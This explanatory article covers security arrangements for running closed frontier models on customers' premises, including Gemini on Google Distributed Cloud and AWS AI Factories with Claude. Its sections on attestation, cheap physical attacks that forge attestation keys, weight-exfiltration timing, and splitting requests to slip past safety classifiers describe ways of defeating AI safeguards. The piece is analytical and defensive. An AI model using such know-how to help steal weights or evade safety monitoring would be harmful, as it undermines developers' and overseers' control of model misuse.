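# Security terms for on-premises, sovereign and classified deployments of closed frontier AI models

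## What it means to run a closed model outside its developer's systems

A closed AI model is one whose developer keeps the trained model to itself and sells only access or, occasionally, a restricted licence. The best-known examples are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. Until recently, these models ran only on computers controlled by the developer or one of its cloud partners. Customers sent text over a network and received text back. Since 2025, developers have begun to let some of these models run elsewhere, including in a bank's own data centre or on a network with no outside connection. Most of the security terms in such deals concern what the developer loses and what the customer hopes to gain from this change.

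### Weights, and why developers keep them

The developer of a closed model guards the files that contain its weights, a very large collection of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. To answer a prompt, a computer turns the text into numbers and combines them with the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for each possible next fragment of text. It picks one, appends it and repeats. Engineers call this process inference. The software that does the arithmetic is fairly generic, and the weights hold nearly everything gained from training, so anyone who can read and copy them can run the model without its developer.

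A model's weights are easier to copy than to train. Closed developers rarely publish the size of their models, but one with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief who copies the files leaves the originals in place, so the owner may not notice. The copy works without contacting the developer, and the developer cannot send commands to it on a disconnected machine. A court can order its deletion, but nobody can prove that no other copy exists. The developer cannot revoke stolen weights the way an owner can change a stolen password. It can only train a better model and wait for the old one to lose its value. Whoever holds the copy can also train it further, which can remove the refusals that the developer trained into it.

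Encrypting a model's files only partly protects its weights, because while the model runs, they have to be in the chip's memory in a form the chip can use. By default, whoever controls the machine can get at them there. Two newer techniques try to change that. Confidential computing uses processor features that keep data and code encrypted or isolated while in use, even from the machine's administrator. In remote attestation, the hardware produces a signed report proving which software it is running, before anyone gives it secrets such as decryption keys.

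Selling access avoids this difficulty and lets the developer charge by use, retire old versions and correct faults for everyone at once. It also lets the developer supervise how the model is used. Each developer has a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the model, and a safety stack, which consists of classifiers, filters and monitoring that are separate from the model's own training. On its own servers, a developer can block a request, investigate a suspicious account and close it. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) describes the resulting split in the market: customers can run models with downloadable weights themselves, under the right licence, but ordinarily cannot run proprietary ones.

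### Customers who cannot use an ordinary cloud service

Customers ordinarily use a closed model by sending prompts either to its developer or to a cloud company that hosts it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, hosts models through its Bedrock service. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* describes AWS as the "data processor" for Bedrock, which in European privacy law means the firm that handles personal data on the customer's behalf. In both cases, the text ends up on machines that other parties own and physically secure.

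Agencies usually can't use a model on the public internet for classified data. Governments keep their most secret material on separate networks, many of which are air-gapped, meaning they have no network connection to the outside world. An agency must also grant an authorization to operate, its formal decision that a system is secure enough for a given class of government data. The US government can exclude the supplier as well as the system through a supply-chain-risk designation, a finding that a company endangers national security systems, which bars it from certain contracts.

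Commercial customers face data-residency rules, which fix where certain data may be stored or processed. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) gives strict data-sovereignty laws as one reason for offering Claude on customers' premises, and names the Turkish bank Akbank among the interested organisations. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, reports that Akbank has to follow local rules on where its data resides. Such rules differ a good deal between countries. KBY Technologies' *Claude On Premises* notes that UK data-protection law allows data to leave the country if the transfer has a lawful basis and safeguards, but that many public bodies and regulated firms choose stricter policies. A customer that says it cannot use the cloud may therefore be bound by its own policy rather than by law.

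Professional secrecy is a separate obstacle. Banks and lawyers owe their clients confidentiality, and in Switzerland a breach of bank secrecy is a crime. In a statement published by AWS, Daniel Bichuetti of Forlex, a Brazilian legal-software company, says many Brazilian law firms need to keep sensitive client data in their own data centres. A cloud provider's assurance that nobody will look at the data may not satisfy such a duty, because the firm has still given the file to an outsider.

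The last reason is that a customer that builds its work around a foreign supplier's model may fear losing it through a price rise, a change of terms or an export ban. *Claude on-premises*, a German trade article (Cornelißen, 2026), says buyers tend to confuse whether the provider can see their data with whether they can carry on if the provider no longer wants to serve them or is no longer allowed to. Moving the machines into the customer's building does much more to protect the data than to secure continued access. For buyers who take continued access seriously, Cornelißen sees no alternative to open models.

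An on-premises deployment runs the model on machines in a building that the customer owns or leases. A sovereign deployment is meant to keep data, operation or both under one country's law and control. Salespeople often use the two terms interchangeably, but they can differ in practice. If an American company operates a server in its Turkish customer's building in Ankara, the deployment is on-premises, but whether it is sovereign depends on how much it matters who operates the server.

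Such deployments probably concern a minority of buyers. Chirag Dekate, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said in TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* that most companies' generative AI would not stay on-premises in the long run, but that some data could never move to the cloud. Until 2025, the owners of such data had to use open models such as Meta's Llama or DeepSeek. That April, Google announced Gemini as the first proprietary frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) for on-premises use, including at air-gapped sites. Anthropic and OpenAI had nothing comparable at the time. Their models followed in December 2026 through AI Factories, a product for customers' own data centres that AWS (2025) had introduced a year earlier.

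Developers have a commercial motive for letting closed models run outside their own systems. Сизов (2026) writes in the Ukrainian news report *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально* that companies increasingly run open models on their own hardware, and that the AWS offer takes Claude into large regulated organisations that a closed model could not otherwise have entered. If so, Anthropic was competing for customers who had never been able to buy from it.

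### Four arrangements

These deals fall roughly into four types. A **dedicated cloud region** is a separate part of a cloud provider's data centres, reserved for one class of customer, such as US agencies with secret data. A **vendor-run installation** is in the customer's building, but only the cloud provider's staff operate it, as with AI Factories. A **sealed appliance**, such as Google's on-premises Gemini, is a server on the customer's site that runs the model but is built so that the customer cannot read the weights. A **customer-run licence** gives the customer the weight files and lets it operate the model itself, under a contract that limits what it does with them.

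| Arrangement | Who owns the building | Who owns the hardware | Who operates it | Who could read the weights | Can it run without an outside network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated cloud region | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | Developer; also the provider, unless the hardware shuts its staff out | Yes, if the provider builds it for an isolated network |
| Vendor-run installation | Customer or its landlord | Usually the provider | Cloud provider only | Developer; also the provider, unless the hardware shuts its staff out | Not as a rule; AWS manages its version through a cloud region |
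| Sealed appliance | Customer or its landlord | Customer or vendor, depending on the contract | Customer or a contractor | Developer; the customer only by defeating the seal | Yes, in air-gapped versions |
| Customer-run licence | Customer or its landlord | Customer | Customer | Customer and developer | Yes |

The column on weights describes what somebody could do, whatever the contract allows. In the first two rows, that depends on the provider's engineering. AWS, for instance, says that its staff have no mechanism for logging in to the host machines or reading their memory. That promise is about customers' data, but the same barrier should also protect weights held in that memory. In the third row, it depends entirely on how good the seal is. The last row has no technical barrier, so a developer has reason to grant such a licence only to a customer it trusts a great deal.

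Ownership of the hardware is less certain than the table suggests. Amazon says the customer contributes physical space and power to an AI Factory, while Wheatley says the customer provides "the physical data center hardware". Amazon's version is more likely, since AWS installs its own chips and network equipment, but Amazon does not specify in its public description who holds legal title to the machines.

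### Hosting the agent without hosting the model

Some products let the customer host much of the system but still fall outside all four types. On 12 November 2026 Anthropic opened a private beta of self-hosted Claude Managed Agents. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. According to Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026), the customer runs every part of the agent service in its own cloud or on its own premises. That covers the harness (the program that calls Claude), the sandbox (an isolated environment where the agent's code runs), the credentials and the session history. It does not cover Claude itself. The customer only chooses whether requests to the model go to Anthropic, to a cloud provider such as AWS, Google or Microsoft, or to a gateway of its own.

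One use Anthropic mentions is an agent that repairs a broken software build. The harness sends a message to wherever the model runs, containing the task and whatever Claude needs to judge it, such as an error log and some source code. Claude replies with a command, the sandbox executes it, and the output goes into the next message. Passwords can stay on the customer's systems throughout, but the code and logs that the agent has to reason about must leave those systems unless the model runs there too.

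So the customer hosts the agent and its records, but the model's weights have not moved. If the connection fails or the provider closes the account, the agent stops. Customers with a zero-data-retention agreement, under which Anthropic does not keep their requests, can apply it here too, but the requests still reach the model's host. Cornelißen quotes the news site The Register, which described this kind of commitment as "a promise rather than a technical barrier".

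A customer with both products could perhaps keep the entire loop on site, because Bedrock is one of the permitted destinations for model requests and AWS says Bedrock endpoints can operate inside an AI Factory. A buyer would want that confirmed in writing. It should also check which product it is buying. KBY Technologies notes that the similarly named Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock, which AWS and Anthropic released as a preview three weeks later, runs in AWS's cloud.

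### Private prompts and unseen misuse

In all of these arrangements, the customer wants to hide its prompts from the developer, and the developer wants to hide its weights from the customer. Both can be done at once, because the same isolated memory can hold the prompts and the weights while keeping out both the customer's administrator and the developer's staff. Attestation lets each party check the software before trusting it with prompts or weights.

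Oversight conflicts with the customer's privacy because safety systems work by reading prompts and answers. Automated classifiers look for requests about, say, building a weapon or breaking into a network, and human investigators follow up and compare what one account did over weeks. Amazon says that model providers have no access to customer content in its on-premises offer, and AWS says that its hardware is designed so that "no one, including AWS" can access the customer's workloads. If both statements hold, no employee of the model provider or AWS can tell a bank's fraud team studying phishing emails from a bank clerk writing them.

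How much this matters depends on the customer. A bank that installs a model is a better risk than an anonymous online subscriber, because it has signed a contract, has a known address and keeps logs for its own regulator. Misuse at a bank comes mostly from rogue employees and stolen logins, which the bank has its own reasons to catch. A security service is a harder case. It may demand more secrecy than any bank, it can do more damage, and the use that a developer would object to may be official policy, in which case nobody inside the service has a reason to report it.

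One partial remedy is for the developer to ship classifiers with the model that refuse requests on the spot without reporting them. This stops crude misuse and keeps prompts private. It does little about a user who splits a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces, because detecting that requires someone to review the whole record. The filters also become less effective if nobody updates them, as users learn to get around them. The installation could instead report only totals, such as the number of refused requests per week, but an intelligence agency may consider even that number secret, and an air-gapped installation has no connection for sending it. The customer can review its own logs, but it would then be supervising itself.

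Beyond those measures, the developer relies on the customer's promises, which outsiders can seldom read. AWS prices each AI Factory individually after a joint assessment with the customer, and covers later hardware in a private addendum. Cornelißen could find no public price or statement of who owns the weights on site. The customer may not have negotiated with the developer, since AWS advertises access to leading models without separate agreements with their developers. Vendors' announcements may not match the signed terms, which may be narrower or omit a point altogether. Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from published standard terms, technical documentation, official statements and the occasional court case in which a clause becomes public.

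## How a sealed appliance keeps the weights from its owner

The best-documented sealed appliance is Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud (GDC), Google's product for running its cloud software on customers' premises. GDC comes in two versions. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes the connected version as Google-managed software on the customer's own hardware, and the air-gapped version as a fully disconnected system on Google-supplied hardware.

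### Loading a protected model

The connected version runs Gemini inside a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer running on a real one. In a confidential one, the processor stops the software that manages the virtual machine from reading its memory. Intel's version, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), isolates the virtual machine, encrypts its memory and lets the hardware attest to what is running, according to Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters*. Nvidia builds a matching confidential mode into its recent GPUs, the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic. When Google launched Gemini on GDC in August 2025, it said the platform supports both.

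Google has not published every detail of how it loads Gemini, but systems of this kind generally work as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights before they leave its own systems. The appliance receives a file that nobody can use without the key, so it matters much less who handles the disk or the cable on the way.
2. The server starts a confidential virtual machine, and the hardware measures the software in it. Measuring means computing a hash, a short number that changes completely if even one bit of the software changes. The processor stores the result where the administrator can't overwrite it.
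3. The processor produces a signed attestation report. It contains the measurement, a random number that the checking party has just supplied, and the fingerprint of a public key generated inside the virtual machine. The random number stops anyone from replaying an old report from an honest machine.
4. The checking party, known as the verifier, confirms that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that the chip's firmware has no known holes, and that the measurement matches software the developer has approved. The GPUs produce reports of their own, which also need checking.
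5. If everything matches, whoever holds the decryption key encrypts it with the virtual machine's public key and sends it over. Only that virtual machine has the private key that opens it.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory and passes them through an encrypted channel to the GPUs, which keep them in their own protected memory while the model runs.

Suppose an administrator changes one line of the serving program so that it also writes the weights to a spare disk. The change alters the program's hash, which no longer matches any that the verifier accepts, so the server doesn't receive the key to decrypt the weights. The server still works, but the administrator has only the encrypted file.

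The measurement identifies the software but doesn't show that it is secure. If the approved program had a bug that let a user export the weights, the hardware would still attest that the approved program was running, and the verifier would release the key. The developer therefore has to keep the software inside the protected space small and give outsiders few ways to interact with it. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, the customer reaches the model through two interfaces, one for sending prompts and one for listing the available models.

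### Who checks, and who holds the key

In the connected version, Intel certifies the processor and Google checks the software. Google Cloud's *Installation requirements* tell the customer to subscribe to Intel's certification service and give Google the access keys. These keys let Google look up certificates for the customer's processors but don't unlock the model. The customer must also open its firewall to an Intel attestation address and to Google's attestation service. Google does not say who holds the key to the weights, but it runs the software check, so it almost certainly controls the key's release too.

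Google's documentation calls this either Intel SGX attestation or Intel TDX attestation. SGX is an older Intel technology that isolates a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. TDX uses an SGX component to sign its reports, so both names are correct.

The checking continues after the model has loaded. Google Cloud requires a constant internet connection between the server and its attestation service. If that connection fails for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines shut down, and the customer can't use the model until the connection is restored.

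Google has less control over this hardware than over its own. In its data centres, Google Cloud starts the chain of trust from Titan, a security chip that it installs across its fleet, much as AWS relies on its Nitro hardware. The connected Gemini customer instead buys a server from Dell. Google's parts list for that server includes a standard security chip, the Trusted Platform Module, but not Titan. To compensate, Google requires the customer to buy exactly the listed configuration, report the serial identifiers of the server and its drives, and run a validation program whose output goes to Google. A Google technician then visits to install the software.

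The online checks can't work behind an air gap, so verification has to happen on the customer's side. The developer could install a verifier on site with a list of approved measurements and stored copies of the chip maker's certificates. It could keep the decryption key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them. Google's datasheet for the air-gapped racks shows such a module, which would suit this purpose, but Google doesn't say whether it holds the key to Gemini. Alternatively, the developer's staff could bring the key and unlock the model after each restart, which is safer for the key but inconvenient for both the developer and the customer.

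A local verifier also goes out of date. If Intel revokes a chip's certificate, or the developer finds a security flaw in software it has already approved, the verifier can't take account of the change until someone brings in an update. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes how staff download software on a connected machine, bring it in on a portable drive, and compare a checksum to confirm that nothing changed on the way. This protects the customer from a corrupted or altered file, but it gives Google no assurance about the machine that receives the file.

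Google relies partly on people to keep the weights from the customer. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* provide generative foundation models such as Gemini only as part of a "Google-Operated Solution". The customer may send requests to the model but may not download any part of it. Presumably, staff answering to Google, rather than the customer's administrators, maintain the machines that hold Gemini, even inside a classified facility. This makes the air-gapped version less of a sealed appliance than the connected one, since Google has people on site.

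### Which Gemini models customers can get

Google has announced more than its documentation covers. Shirodkar (2025), in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*, promised Google's most capable models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, with contexts of a million tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word). SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reported in August that the air-gapped version was generally available and the connected version was in preview. Google said it supported Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger 2.5 Pro.

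The technical documentation for the connected version specifies a Dell server with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, the generation before Blackwell, and lists only one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a context of 128,000 tokens. In April 2026 Sambi announced a preview of "the latest Gemini Flash models" on Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra for connected customers, and said that air-gapped customers already had support. In July 2026 Google Cloud's *Order Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API* still limited the preview to evaluation and testing, with no commercial use.

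What an air-gapped customer gets is less clear. Google Cloud's *Available Generative AI models* lists no Gemini models for that version, only two embedding models, which turn text into numbers for searching. *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported an October update with Gemini-based enterprise search, new Nvidia systems and "broader model support". Gemini clearly runs there, but the public material does not establish which release.

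| | Connected | Air-gapped |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Customer buys a certified Dell server | Google supplies complete racks |
| Nvidia chips | H200 in the documentation; Blackwell in preview | Hopper (the H200's generation) and Blackwell |
| Gemini models publicly named | 2.5 Flash; "latest" Flash models in preview | 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro at launch; current list unclear |
| Status | Preview, for testing only as of July 2026 | Generally available since August 2025 |
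| Attestation | Continuous, through Google and Intel | On site; method not public |

### Cirrascale's appliance

Cirrascale, a cloud company in San Diego, began offering a third route in April 2026. VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) describes a Google-certified Dell server with eight Nvidia GPUs, which can be installed in Cirrascale's data centre or the customer's. Either Cirrascale or the customer can own it. Dave Driggers, Cirrascale's chief executive, told VentureBeat that Gemini resides only in volatile memory, so the model is gone as soon as the power is off. He also said that tampering shuts the machine down and leaves a marker, after which it has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google.

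The power claim comes from that interview. Cirrascale doesn't repeat it on its product page, and Google doesn't make it in its documentation for the connected version. In a narrow sense it is surely true, because any server loses the decrypted weights in its memory when the power is cut. The stronger reading, that the drives hold no copy, even an encrypted one, is doubtful. For what looks like a very similar Dell server, Google specifies six drives, about 92 terabytes in all, for data belonging to the confidential virtual machines. Google doesn't say whether that data includes encrypted weights. If it doesn't, the server would have to fetch the whole model again after every power cut, and a disconnected server would have nowhere to fetch it from. More likely, an encrypted copy survives while the readable copy and the key disappear.

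VentureBeat describes the appliance as fully disconnected from the internet and from Google, and Cirrascale advertises both connected and air-gapped versions. But the only Gemini setup that Google documents for a customer-owned Dell server shuts down after half an hour offline. A disconnected appliance needs some other way to check attestation, and neither company has described one in public. Driggers explained that the server gets new models by connecting briefly to Google over a private line or, for customers who can never allow that, Cirrascale takes the old server away, purges it and delivers another.

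Driggers called the product "full blown Gemini" with nothing missing, which may be true, but Google's April announcement for connected customers covered only Flash models. Anyone paying for a particular version of Gemini should have that version named in the order.

### How long it takes to copy a terabyte

Take again the hypothetical model with a trillion weights at one byte each. Its terabyte is eight trillion bits. It would just fit in the 1,128 gigabytes of memory on the eight GPUs in Google's certified server. The time needed to copy it is the number of bits divided by the speed of the connection:

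| Connection | Time to copy 1 TB |
|---|---|
| 10 Mbit/s, a deliberately tight limit | 9.3 days |
| 100 Mbit/s, the minimum upload speed Google requires on site | 22 hours |
| 1 Gbit/s, the minimum download speed | 2.2 hours |
| 100 Gbit/s, the port joining the server to the customer's network | 80 seconds |

These figures are best cases, since real connections rarely run at full speed. However, a thief could halve them all by first rounding each weight to half a byte, and the model would still be usable.

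Inside a developer's data centre, limiting outbound traffic is a good defence because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. A server that writes 10,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends out about 0.3 Mbit/s. The developer could limit that server to 10 Mbit/s without any user noticing. A thief who broke into it would then need more than nine days of continuous transfer to copy the weights, which leaves time for an alarm to go off and somebody to respond. Carrying the data out by hand is also hard, because the developer controls the doors, the cameras and the spare disks.

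In the customer's building, the customer runs those controls. A customer who wants to steal the weights can remove the limit, or bypass the internet line by copying them to a machine in the next rack at up to 100 Gbit/s. It can also let a slow copy run for nine days without anyone at the developer seeing it. The limit still helps against outside hackers and the customer's own employees, provided the customer wants to stop them. The developer could also put a limit inside the confidential virtual machine, where the owner can't change it, but an attacker who can already read that machine's memory has no reason to send the weights through its approved outbound connection. Protection against a dishonest owner therefore depends almost entirely on the encryption and attestation.

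### A curious administrator

Confidential computing protects the weights best against an employee of the customer who has full control of the server's software and tries to read them. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) summarises the chip makers' promise that data stays private even if an attacker has completely taken over the kernel, the core of the operating system. An administrator working only through software can restart the server, cut off its network access or delete its files, but would need a flaw in the protection itself to read the weights.

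Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists several such flaws in a timeline of the field. CacheWarp in 2023 was the first software-based attack to defeat the integrity protection in SEV-SNP, AMD's counterpart to TDX. TDXdown and Heckler affected Intel's technology in 2024, and in the same year a method called HyperTheft extracted model weights from a protected environment. Chip makers can often fix software attacks with new firmware, and the verifier can then refuse machines that haven't installed it. This works better for a connected server that reports to Google throughout the day than for an air-gapped one that gets its updates on a portable drive. Even so, an administrator who is merely curious is unlikely to discover a new processor flaw.

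### What the physical attacks changed

In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, an attack on trusted execution environments (TEEs), the general term for hardware-protected spaces such as confidential virtual machines. The attacker must be able to open the server and attach a device that inspects the traffic between the processor and its memory. Earlier estimates had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but The Hacker News (2025) reported that the researchers built theirs from ordinary electronic parts for less than $1,000.

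The attack works on servers with DDR5 memory, the current standard. It recovered secret keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, even with a newer AMD feature meant to hide encrypted data from observers. Two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, became public weeks earlier but worked only on older DDR4 memory, according to SecurityWeek.

Some of the recovered keys were attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy. For a model developer, this is worse than a leak from one server's memory, because anyone with an attestation key can forge the signed report. An attacker can run any software and sign a statement that it is the approved program in a protected virtual machine. The report has a valid signature and the expected measurement, so the verifier releases the key to the weights. Nvidia's GPUs are also affected, because their attestation relies on the processor's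 confidential virtual machine. The researchers showed that they could pass Nvidia's checks while running AI workloads with no protection.

They did not demonstrate this on Gemini. But Google's certified server for the connected version uses an Intel Xeon processor with TDX and DDR5 memory, so it is in the affected class of hardware.

Intel and AMD responded with advisories. Neither plans to issue mitigations, according to SC Media, and both treat physical attacks of this kind as outside what the technology is meant to stop. A public response from Nvidia is harder to find. The weakness lies in how the processors encrypt memory, so a real fix would probably require new chips.

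The chip makers' position is reasonable for an ordinary cloud, where the provider guards the building and customers mostly worry about its software and system administrators. A sealed appliance puts the same chips in a building owned by the party they are meant to keep out. The manufacturers never claimed that their chips would withstand physical attack by an owner, though some marketing for products built on them gives that impression. VentureBeat, for instance, wrote that under Cirrascale's protections "even physical possession of the hardware" gives no access to the model.

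### The technician, the thief and the state

A bribed technician has the access that the administrator lacks. The technician could work for the customer, Cirrascale or Dell, whose support contract in Google's parts list includes next-day site visits. The equipment is now cheap enough that money is no obstacle, but the technician still needs skill and time alone with an open server, and probably has to switch it off first. In the connected version, Google would see the interruption, though it would look much like routine maintenance.

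Google already collects the identifiers of each server and its drives. If it also ties attestation to the processors in those servers, a key extracted from an unrelated second-hand machine would be useless, and the technician would have to attack the customer's own server. Google hasn't said whether it does this. The other obstacles are conventional ones, such as locked rooms, cameras and a rule against working alone. They are inexpensive and effective, but the customer has to maintain them.

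A thief who steals the server is in a worse position than the technician in most respects. Google's certified machine weighs 113 kilograms, and moving it means cutting the power, which erases the readable weights. Switching it back on doesn't by itself restore them, because the machine has to pass attestation before it gets the key. Google can refuse a machine that the customer has reported stolen. In an air-gapped system, the stolen server can't get the key if the verifier and the hardware security module stay behind. If the thief takes them too, protection depends on how well the security module resists tampering and whether it needs credentials that only Google's staff have.

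The thief may still get an encrypted copy of the weights, if the drives contain one, and can keep it in case the key leaks later. A customer could get such a copy without stealing a server, because Google's parts list includes a Dell service that lets the customer keep failed drives instead of returning them. Companies buy this service to protect their own data, but it would also leave them with whatever Google had stored on the drives.

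A state with a laboratory can do everything above with more money and patience. It can buy identical servers to practise on, take chips apart, and order the technician to cooperate instead of paying a bribe. If university researchers can extract attestation keys with $1,000 of equipment, a developer should assume that a capable intelligence service can too. When the state is also the customer, it has permanent possession of the machine and no reason to report the theft. Google's own operators would make an attack on the air-gapped version harder to hide, but they would probably need that state's security clearance to enter a classified facility.

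The developer's best protection against this adversary is its choice of what to ship and to whom. Google offers the connected preview in fifteen countries, the United States and fourteen of its allies. The only model in the technical documentation is from the smaller, cheaper Flash line, so its theft would harm Google less than the theft of its strongest model. Google hasn't given theft as the reason for either limit.

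## Installations that the cloud provider runs in the customer's building

Google designs its appliance to resist a customer who has sole possession of it. Amazon avoids much of that problem with AWS AI Factories because AWS staff run the servers. The servers are in the customer's data centre but work like a small, private part of Amazon's cloud.

### Who supplies what

The customer provides an owned or leased data centre with enough power and cooling. AWS installs everything else: AI chips (its own Trainium or Nvidia's GPUs), networking, storage and software, all of the same design as in its public cloud. Installation takes about three to six months after the customer hands over the finished site.

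Only AWS personnel may operate the infrastructure. The customer decides which accounts can use it, and may share it with a "trusted community", such as the agencies of one government. In TechTarget's *AWS AI Factories target hybrid cloud AI infrastructure*, the consultant Larry Carvalho said the work needs people on site, or "boots on the ground". Partners can already install Outposts, an older AWS product for customers' sites, but Carvalho thought some customers would prefer Amazon to do the work itself.

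The model's developer has the smallest role in these installations. On Bedrock, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, AWS operates the inference stack, meaning the servers and software that produce the answers. Anthropic has to trust AWS with the weights, as it already does in the public cloud, but the building now belongs to the customer.

### From a prompt to an answer

Suppose a fraud analyst at a bank asks Claude to summarise a week of suspicious transfers. AWS describes the parts of the route separately, and together they suggest the following sequence:

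1. The analyst types the question into one of the bank's applications. The application attaches the transfer records and sends a request with the bank's AWS credentials.
2. The request crosses the bank's internal network to a private connection point that AWS has set up in the same building. It does not touch the public internet.
3. A Bedrock endpoint, the address that accepts requests for the model, receives it inside the AI Factory. AWS's access-control system checks that this account may use Claude.
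4. Bedrock passes the text to the chips that hold the weights, and they compute the answer. AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* names the software for this step as Mantle, the engine behind all Bedrock models.
5. The answer returns by the same route. If the bank has set the application to keep a record, the application writes one to whatever storage the bank has chosen.

The last step is where a customer could most easily send data out of the building by accident. An AI Factory has its own storage, but its users can also reach storage in AWS's public cloud. If a programmer at the bank saves the exchanges there, the transfer records in them leave the site, even though Claude processed them on the premises.

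### What stays on site and what doesn't

AWS divides the system into a data plane, which handles the customer's data and runs the models, and management functions, which control the machines and accounts. The data plane stays in the AI Factory unless the customer connects it to outside services. The customer reaches the management functions through a parent Region, one of the groups of data centres that make up AWS's public cloud. The AI Factory appears in the customer's account as another Availability Zone, AWS's term for a separate location within a Region.

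| Function | Where it happens |
|---|---|
| Prompts, answers and the model's computation | On site |
| Training and fine-tuning of the customer's own models | On site |
| Fast local storage (S3 Express One Zone, EBS) | On site |
| Ordinary S3 storage and databases such as DynamoDB | Parent Region, if the customer chooses to use them |
| Management console and standard AWS interfaces | Parent Region |
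| Logs and measurements that AWS needs to run the machines | Not specified in AWS's FAQ |

Even if it contains no prompts, the operating data in the last row could show how many people at a ministry use the model and when their use suddenly rises. The customer selects the parent Region, which may be in another country. KBY Technologies advises buyers to ask AWS which logs, metrics and other telemetry leave the premises and where they go.

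On the public evidence, an AI Factory cannot run disconnected. Cornelißen found no description of offline operation from AWS or Anthropic, and reports that Anthropic describes the running installation as connected to the customer's existing AWS services. Business Quarter concludes that local inference doesn't make the service independent of AWS's public cloud.

A short break in the connection might not stop the model, since the weights, the chips and the Bedrock endpoint are in the building. But if the permission check in step 3 depends on the Region, requests could start to fail within minutes or hours. Google gives a limit of 30 minutes for its connected appliance, while AWS gives no figure in its FAQ. A hospital or bank that needs the model to keep working when the connection fails should ask for a contract that states a tested figure for how long it will run.

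In principle, the AI Factory's parent region could be one of AWS's isolated regions for classified work. The whole system would then be off the internet, but the AI Factory would still depend on a larger AWS installation elsewhere.

### The December 2026 launch

Amazon presented the arrangement with Anthropic at its re:Invent conference. Customers can choose among Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. Cornelißen says access to Fable, Anthropic's most capable public line, depends on the country, and Wheatley says it is available in "a limited number of regions". Neither lists the countries or explains the limit. Anthropic may want to keep its most valuable weights in fewer places, or export rules may play a part.

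The installations can also serve Anthropic's applications, including Claude Code for programming and Claude Cowork for office work. This could matter to a chip maker or trading firm that doesn't let its source code leave the building.

AWS lists OpenAI's models beside Claude as running entirely within the customer's data centre. A Turkish newspaper report, Sabah's *Şirketler yapay zekayı kendi sunucularında çalıştırabilecek* (2026), also covers both developers. AWS's product page doesn't name individual OpenAI models. Business Quarter treats them as proprietary, but OpenAI has also released open-weight models that anyone can run, so a buyer should ask which models are included.

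Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic bring Claude on-premises via AI Factories* (2026) names three organisations "looking to bring Claude on-premises": Akbank, Forlex and the Brazilian state-controlled energy company Petrobras. Wheatley writes that Akbank is already using Claude on-premises, but Amazon says only that the bank is looking to do so. The installation time also makes immediate use unlikely, unless the bank had a site ready before the launch. In its statement for AWS, Petrobras praises AI Factories for helping it meet regulatory requirements but doesn't mention Claude. Cornelißen points out that Amazon names no European customer.

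Amazon also lists among the main points of the launch that AWS "meets the security requirements set by Anthropic", but does not say there what the requirements are. Сизов reports Amazon as saying that a new generation of its Nitro hardware is one reason Anthropic allowed Claude on customers' premises. When OpenAI introduced its models on AWS, it stressed that customers could keep their existing security and governance procedures, but this does not cover what OpenAI requires to protect its weights. An outsider would want to know what both developers require, for instance who may enter the server room and what happens to a failed drive.

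### Nitro and "Zero Operator Access"

AWS's promise that its staff can't log in to the host machines or read their memory depends on its Nitro System. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) describes three main parts. Nitro Cards are circuit boards that handle networking and storage separately from the main processor. The Nitro Hypervisor, which divides the server into virtual machines, has no command line or remote login. A security chip guards against unauthorised firmware and physical attacks.

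AWS engineers can still manage such a server, but only through a fixed set of authenticated and logged commands. They can presumably restart a faulty machine or take it out of service, but no command shows them what is in a customer's memory. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes extending this idea to the Bedrock software that runs the models. It claims that the design, which Amazon calls Zero Operator Access, eliminates "any technical means" for AWS operators to access customer data.

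The claim covers the developer too, since Anthropic doesn't operate Claude on Bedrock. *AWS builds out AI strategy with data management, context and on-prem Anthropic* (Albertson, 2026) quotes a keynote in which AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, went further. He said that not even Amazon's employees could access customers' data, and that "No other cloud provider can make this claim." That last statement is doubtful, since Google's confidential virtual machines serve much the same purpose.

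It is unclear how much the new generation, Nitro v7, adds to this. AWS made almost the same promise for Nvidia GPUs and Trainium chips in April 2024 (AWSInsider, 2024). The launch details in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) are mostly about speed. Nitro v7 carries 1.6 terabits per second, four times as much as v6. It may contain security improvements that Anthropic examined in private, but the public case for it relies mainly on Amazon's own statements.

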